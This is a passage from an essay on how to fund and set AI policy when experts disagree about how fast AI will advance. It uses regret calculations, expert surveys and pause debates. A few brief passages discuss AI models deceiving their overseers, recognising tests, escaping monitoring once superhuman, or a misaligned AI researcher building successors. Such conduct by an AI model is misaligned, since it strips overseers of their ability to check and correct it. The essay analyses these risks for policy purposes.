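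Shared support has not yet led to much action. Both camps want measures such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. They blame the difficulty of ordinary policymaking, which needs laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A measure that everyone mildly favours may also have nobody willing to fight for it. It is plausible that shared support makes work more likely to happen, but there is little evidence of this so far in American AI policy.

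### Resilience and "no regret" policies

Kapoor and Narayanan's own strategy is resilience. They take the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It involves preparing for shocks, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do, so that harm is less likely to follow and any damage is limited.

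They describe most of their proposals as "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI. Some protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Others build knowledge and capacity, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The rest deal with harm more directly, for example through early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

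Kapoor and Narayanan treat some other measures separately, including open model releases and competition between regulators. These would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness helps little with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

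Calling such work "no regret" also overstates the case. In the example above, robust work has a regret of 5 or 2, because the funder could have achieved more by guessing the future correctly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly points out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present problems, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. It adds that people easily overlook these losses, since nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

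### What each kind of work would achieve

Work can have a positive value in both futures and still get most of that value from one of them. Suppose the robust work in the example were worth 8 in a fast future and 2 in a slow one. Its worst regret would still be 5, the lowest of any option, but it would not have the highest expected value at any probability of a fast future. So it matters whether a measure is about equally useful in both futures or only somewhat useful in one of them. No study has measured this for the main candidates, so the comparisons below are judgements based on what each camp expects.

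Defence against cyberattacks and biological threats is probably the work whose value differs least between the camps' futures. In the normal-technology future, most of the danger comes from people misusing AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the kind of security testing that technology companies already have. They note that free tools have for years found software flaws far faster than any person could, and that these tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. They also favour the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which works whether or not an attacker used AI.

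If AI improves very quickly, attackers get better tools sooner, so the same defences become more urgent. A hostile superhuman AI might get around them, which limits their value in the most extreme version of that future. Much work remains in either case. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI to create biological threats, including the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises revealed gaps in American capabilities.

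Better oversight of capable models is also valuable in both futures. It includes monitoring what AI agents do and helping people check work they could not judge alone. In the normal-technology future, firms need it because agents are not yet reliable enough to handle high-stakes work unsupervised. In the rapid-progress future, AI companies need it to watch the systems that do their research. Oversight may be worth more in that future, but for a shorter time, because that camp expects such controls to fail once AI is superhuman.

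The value of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, depends more on which camp is right. If AI companies hand their research to systems that can recognize a test, looking inside those systems may be one of the few ways to discover goals that nobody intended. Kapoor and Narayanan also see a use for it, since examining a model's internals gives people an advantage over a deceptive model. But they regard deception as an engineering problem that several other safeguards would help to contain, so their approach depends less on interpretability succeeding. The research could also come too late to help if AI advances as quickly as the fastest forecasts predict.

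The science of generalization, which studies how well what a model learns in training carries over to new situations, is also useful in both futures but probably worth far more in the rapid one. A hospital needs to know whether a tool that passed its developer's tests will work on the hospital's patients. Even without this research, it can find out by trying the tool on less important decisions first, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect organizations to adopt AI in that order. A company whose AI is about to design its successor may have no time for such trials and much more to lose.

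Whistleblower protection is also more valuable if AI advances quickly. In a slow future it helps expose ordinary misconduct, such as a company misreporting its safety tests, though customers, journalists and courts might eventually uncover that anyway. If a company secretly accelerated its research, an employee could be the only person able to warn the government in time. The protection costs so little that this difference hardly affects the decision to provide it.

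Incident reporting is worth more if AI spreads slowly, because each report can then improve the next product or rule, as accident investigations do in aviation. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and that an existing database of incidents relies on news coverage. If progress is rapid, reports of near misses inside AI companies could still provide a warning. But learning from incidents requires surviving the early ones and having time to respond, and forecasters who expect rapid progress doubt that these conditions will hold.

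The value of audits depends on what the auditors examine. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, auditors need to check finished products before hospitals and banks buy them. Rapid progress would require them to inspect models during training and inside the company, before anyone outside can use them. The camps agree on audits at both stages, but a tight budget would force them to choose. Disclosure rules have a similar problem. CSET notes that the early transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on how far companies have automated their own research, which is what the rapid-progress camp most wants to know.

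The main difficulty with building government expertise is time. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate well, because waiting for the uncertainty to clear may leave too little time. They think optimists and pessimists should agree on this even if they would later use the capacity differently. That capacity would let a government write sensible rules in a slow future and recognize a dangerous model in a fast one. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many such preparations may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029. Governments are least likely to have expertise in the fastest future, where it would be extremely valuable. It therefore makes sense for them to begin with what they can finish quickly, such as hiring a small team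 that can test models.

### What safety researchers would fund

Surveys of researchers offer a partial check on these judgements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers shared priorities ranging from audit techniques to the risk of losing control, but does not rank them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced a ranking in *Expert Survey* by asking 53 experts to rate the areas they knew best from a list of 105.

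The experts gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. Importance measured whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. Tractability measured whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. These are the average scores for some of the areas closest to the work discussed above:

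| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
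| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The scores support oversight and testing as good uses of a modest budget. They also suggest that applying existing interpretability methods is affordable, while gaining a deep understanding of how models reason probably needs a larger programme lasting several years. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn, which is related to the science of generalization, scored near the bottom. A two-year deadline puts such work at a disadvantage, so its low scores are weak evidence of its value if AI takes decades to develop.

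The ranking of the areas is fragile. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first overall, but only three people rated its importance. All three gave it 5, and if one had given it 4, it would have dropped to third. Only about a tenth of the 515 invited researchers took part, and they mostly rated their own fields. The survey covered only technical research, so it has no scores for whistleblower protection or government expertise.

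The survey by O'Brien and colleagues found more agreement about finding dangers than about removing them. The five areas with the least disagreement all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection, while the experts differed most over how to build safety mechanisms. We would expect this pattern if better information is useful to people with very different expectations. But the survey did not ask for separate ratings in a fast and a slow future, so its results can't show that any area is equally valuable in both.

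Affordable measures may not be enough. The experts surveyed for MIT judged that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would make harm from AI less severe. Even with those measures, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of the 24 risks they considered, and above 10% for five of them, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. A funder who accepts those estimates has good reason to support work that pays off in every camp's future, but also to look for ways to reduce the remaining risk.

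## The case for betting on a disputed future

Some people would rather fund work aimed at one disputed future, because agreement shows which work people will support but not how much good another year of it would do. They argue that the most valuable work may concern an unlikely future that few people are preparing for, and that money for popular measures may only replace what someone else would have given. Requiring agreement would also rule out some of the strongest measures, such as a pause in AI development, because they might help in one future and do harm in another.

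### How much an extra year of work changes

The first argument depends on leverage, meaning how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular future arrived. If one future has a 10% chance and another has a 50% chance, work aimed at the less likely one is the better choice when its leverage is more than five times as great.

The philosopher Toby Ord at first argued mostly for patience. In 2014, when surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, he warned in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Research that starts decades early may address the wrong danger, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. But early recruitment, training and changes of direction could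 be worth ten times as much as later ones, because their benefits build up.

But there might not be a "later". Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the five decades after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects each doubling of effort to add about the same chance of solving it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the effort the problem will ever receive. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on late AI, is

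V = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI, p is the probability of each, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three factors, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but by their estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable, mainly because they expected late AI to receive ten times as much effort.

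Only five to eight people estimated each term, and they disagreed widely. Taking the lowest answer for every term gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt built a second model, in which work on a problem attracts more work in proportion. In that model, effort on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as effort on early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. His "early" period ended in 2035, so it now covers most of the dates that the rapid-progress camp proposes.

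Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares fully automated AI research arriving by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It considers how well the future is likely to go if an AI takeover is prevented, which earlier work had mostly left out. Prevention is worth more if that future is likely to go well. The note's two writers separately estimated the value of that future, allowing for dangers such as a handful of people seizing power. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ almost fivefold, but both are higher for 2035 than for 2027, by 29% and 54%.

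Leaving aside which date is likelier, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer the 2027 case only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. For work on improving the future if no takeover happens, it tentatively favours the latest date. The writers warn that they might have reversed their ranking if they had made the same estimates on another day.

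Whether to take a degree can depend on how much more leverage early work has. Levin (2026) considers a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. If 15% of the important decisions about AI fall before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036, the student loses 15 points of influence and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking. But Levin gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in the following eight years, which raises the loss to 45 points while the gain stays at 18. Any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the decision. Levin adapted the figure of three from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it may be totally wrong.

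Leverage is a good reason not to ignore a future just because it is unlikely. But estimates of leverage have no better basis than the probabilities of catastrophe that Kapoor and Narayanan reject, and people can easily choose them to suit the future they already expect.

### Whether agreed work needs more support

The second argument follows from Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns. Suppose an agreed programme has $100 million and a disputed one has $10 million, and that doubling either budget would do equal good in any future where the programme helps. The agreed programme helps in every future, but an extra dollar for the disputed one does ten times as much good if the future it is meant for arrives. The disputed programme is therefore the better use of that dollar if its future has more than a 10% chance of arriving. If the two budgets were equal, it would never be the better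 use.

This argument assumes that popular measures already have money and staff. The lack of federal action on transparency rules and audits suggests that, in American AI policy, many of them don't.

A disputed cause can also gain powerful supporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of his researchers had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September his colleague Jakub Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet according to the petition, quoted in Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace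 AI development, so the cause may still be short of engineers to build what it needs.

People also disagree about which futures the safety field neglects. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early AI, while specialists may already be betting on it too heavily. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* claims nearly the opposite about specialists, that much of their work is most useful if advanced AI is over 15 years away. Levin suspects that the field divides its effort roughly as it should. A funder could make progress on this question by counting the people and money behind each specific task, which would be easier than forecasting AI.

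### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

In the clearest example, Lifland and colleagues called in November 2026 for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They fear that companies would use a misaligned superhuman AI researcher to build its successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and maybe the finished model. The group's July plan had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force companies to disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries.

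If AI is a normal technology, a pause would delay its benefits to prevent a disaster that would not have happened. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting who may use powerful AI makes society less safe. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that when many products depend on a few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also leave safety research to the few people inside AI companies who have full access. In their reply to Derek Thompson, also published there, they add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a country relied on restrictions and someone then found a much cheaper way to train a model, dangerous abilities would spread before anyone had built other defences.

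This argument applies only partly to a pause, which stops everyone from building a stronger model rather than limiting who may use an existing one. A pause could let defenders keep using today's models and give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release could help defenders in a similar way. But enforcing a long pause would probably require licences and inspections of data centres, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would keep growing.

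In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its models, which gave restriction a real test. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by cutting off every customer, and the models stayed offline for several weeks. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argued that locking models down does not protect people. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that a focus on keeping models from attackers could draw money away from fixing vulnerable systems. The episode shows how fast a government can act, but neither piece counted the attacks that the shutdown prevented or allowed, so we can't tell whether it made people safer.

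A bet that could do harm requires more confidence. In the previous section's invented example, the bet on fast AI had a higher expected payoff than robust work if fast AI was more than 44% likely. If the bet did harm in a slow future, with a payoff of −4 instead of 1, fast AI would have to be more than 64% likely.

A policy's harm also depends on whether people can undo it. A government can lift a pause, but that may not restore the conditions that existed before it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) reports Ord's view that a moratorium could backfire because unused chips might accumulate and many developers might gather just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. Ord, who supports a moratorium, thinks it could instead come to seem normal and become easier to maintain.

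The July petition is a less drastic bet. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but does not yet ask for a pause. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the main loss would be the cost of developing the tools. Someone who distrusts government control of AI might still object, because a government that has the tools may be more willing to use them.

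### Dividing the money

Ord's example of a town near a volcano shows why a plan can be robust even if its parts are not. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others expect it to take ten years or more. An evacuation plan can be ready within a year. Earthworks to divert the lava would take longer but could save the town itself. The evacuation plan prepares the town for an early eruption and the earthworks for a late one, so doing both prepares it for either.

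The same can happen in the funding example. The table assumes that half the money achieves half the result.

| Use of the budget | Payoff if AI is fast | Payoff if AI is slow | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on robust work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All on the fast bet | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| All on the slow bet | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Half on each bet | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 60% on the fast bet, 40% on the slow bet | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
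| Two thirds on robust work, one third on the fast bet | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Splitting the money evenly between the two bets gives a lower worst regret than the robust work, although each bet alone gives a higher one. A funder who judged projects one at a time by minimax regret would therefore reject both bets, even though together they do better by that measure. The division in the last row has the smallest worst regret of any among these three programmes. Most of its money goes to robust work, so the calculation supports adding a bet to agreed work more than it supports replacing that work.

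The portfolio does less well under other rules. No division between the two bets guarantees more than 4.6, so a funder who cares most about the worst payoff should choose the robust work, which guarantees 5. Someone who trusts a particular probability also gains nothing by splitting, because the average of two bets is never worth more than the better one. Splitting mainly protects against having the wrong probability.

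Diminishing returns strengthen the case for a portfolio. If results grew with the square root of spending, half a programme's budget would achieve 71% of the full result. The even split would then yield 7.8 in a fast future and 5.7 in a slow one, more than spending everything on robust work would yield in either. Diminishing returns are a realistic assumption where funders support the best projects first and weaker ones later.

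Some work has the opposite pattern. Half the staff needed to verify a treaty may achieve far less than half the verification. If half the budget achieved only a quarter of the result, the even split would yield 2.75 in one future and 2 in the other, much less than robust work yields in either. A pause is an extreme case, because a legislature cannot hedge by pausing half the companies and letting the rest continue.

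The result also depends on spillovers, the effects of work aimed at one future if the other arrives. If the fast bet were worth 3 in a slow future instead of 1, the even split would be worth 5.5 and 5 in the two futures, at least as much as robust work in each. Forethought gives a reason to expect this, since researchers who prepare for early AI can move on to other problems if it doesn't come. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that work aimed at a slow future can also help in a fast one, because even an unfinished research programme could give future AIs doing research a direction to follow, though people would have to trust those AIs to continue it faithfully.

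Harmful spillovers can cancel the benefit of splitting. If the fast bet yielded −3 in a slow future, the even split would yield only 2 there, and its worst regret would be 5, no better than that of robust work. A foundation that paid one group to promote open models and another to restrict them might achieve little, because its grantees would be working against each other.

### Paying for answers, or waiting for them

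A third option is to find out which future is coming before choosing. Suppose, in the example, that fast AI has a 40% chance. Robust work is then the best single choice, with a payoff of 5. A funder who knew the answer in advance would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7, or 8.2. A perfect answer would be worth up to the difference of 3.2, which justifies spending a lot on research into the disputed questions.

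The answer also has to come in time. If it came too late to help in a fast future, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 7, or 4.2, which is less than the value of starting the robust work at once. Smaller flaws can have a similar effect. If the signal is right 75% of the time and the delay halves what anyone can achieve in a fast future, waiting is worth 4.85.

The November forecasts suggest how short the warning could be. In less than three months, Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from the end of 2028 to 2027, then about 2 to 14 months away. That would be enough time to move researchers between projects, but probably not to train new ones or build a system for verifying a treaty. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only blunt measures will remain.

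A signal may also fail to persuade people. Tadepalli examined the same METR estimate and still didn't expect superintelligence in 2027. In the debate over catastrophe, answering the best single question that could be resolved by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between forecasters.

A government can act on evidence without persuading both camps. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful, and to count better evidence among the benefits of any policy. They also favour more funding for joint studies by people with opposing views. For instance, a study that established how criminals use AI could improve defences even if it did not settle the argument about superintelligence.

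Holding money back has its own risks. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concluded that funders should probably spend more right away. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The foundation collapsed later that year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

### When each policy is better

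The best policy depends on who is choosing. A legislature usually has the most reason to prefer work that forecasters on all sides support. It needs votes from people who expect different futures, its mistakes affect everyone, and it often cannot adopt half of a measure. It should bet on a disputed future only if the evidence for that future is strong enough to outweigh the harm of being wrong, or if delay would remove the option and the bet is easy to reverse. Developing the tools for a pause in AI development meets the second condition more easily than pausing does.

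A large foundation can divide its budget, so a portfolio will usually suit it better than a bet on one disputed future, if each part is large enough to work and the parts don't undermine one another. Work based on what forecasters agree on should get a large share where it is short of money, and a smaller share where governments or companies already fund it.

Individuals and small charities have more reason to bet. Ord recommends that people specialize, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible date. He also thinks it is a mistake for them to minimize regret. Someone whose project AI makes obsolete may feel foolish, but that doesn't mean they chose badly. Suppose a project would be worthless if advanced AI arrived before it had an effect. If the chance of that is q, the project's potential benefit must be at least 1/(1 − q) times that of an immediate alternative. Ord puts q at 20%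 for a book that takes five years to have an effect, so the book needs to be only 1.25 times as good. At 80%, a figure closer to what the rapid-progress camp now expects, it would have to be five times as good. A long project may still be worthwhile at those odds for someone with a rare chance to found an institution, but not for most people choosing between ordinary jobs. If early AI safety work is also more neglected, the long project would need an even larger benefit.

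Waiting makes sense for actions that are costly, hard to reverse and quick to carry out once the evidence arrives. An emergency restriction on a model is one such action; the June order took effect almost immediately. But the expertise to judge whether a restriction is justified takes years to build, so a government that intends to wait for evidence has to start hiring now.
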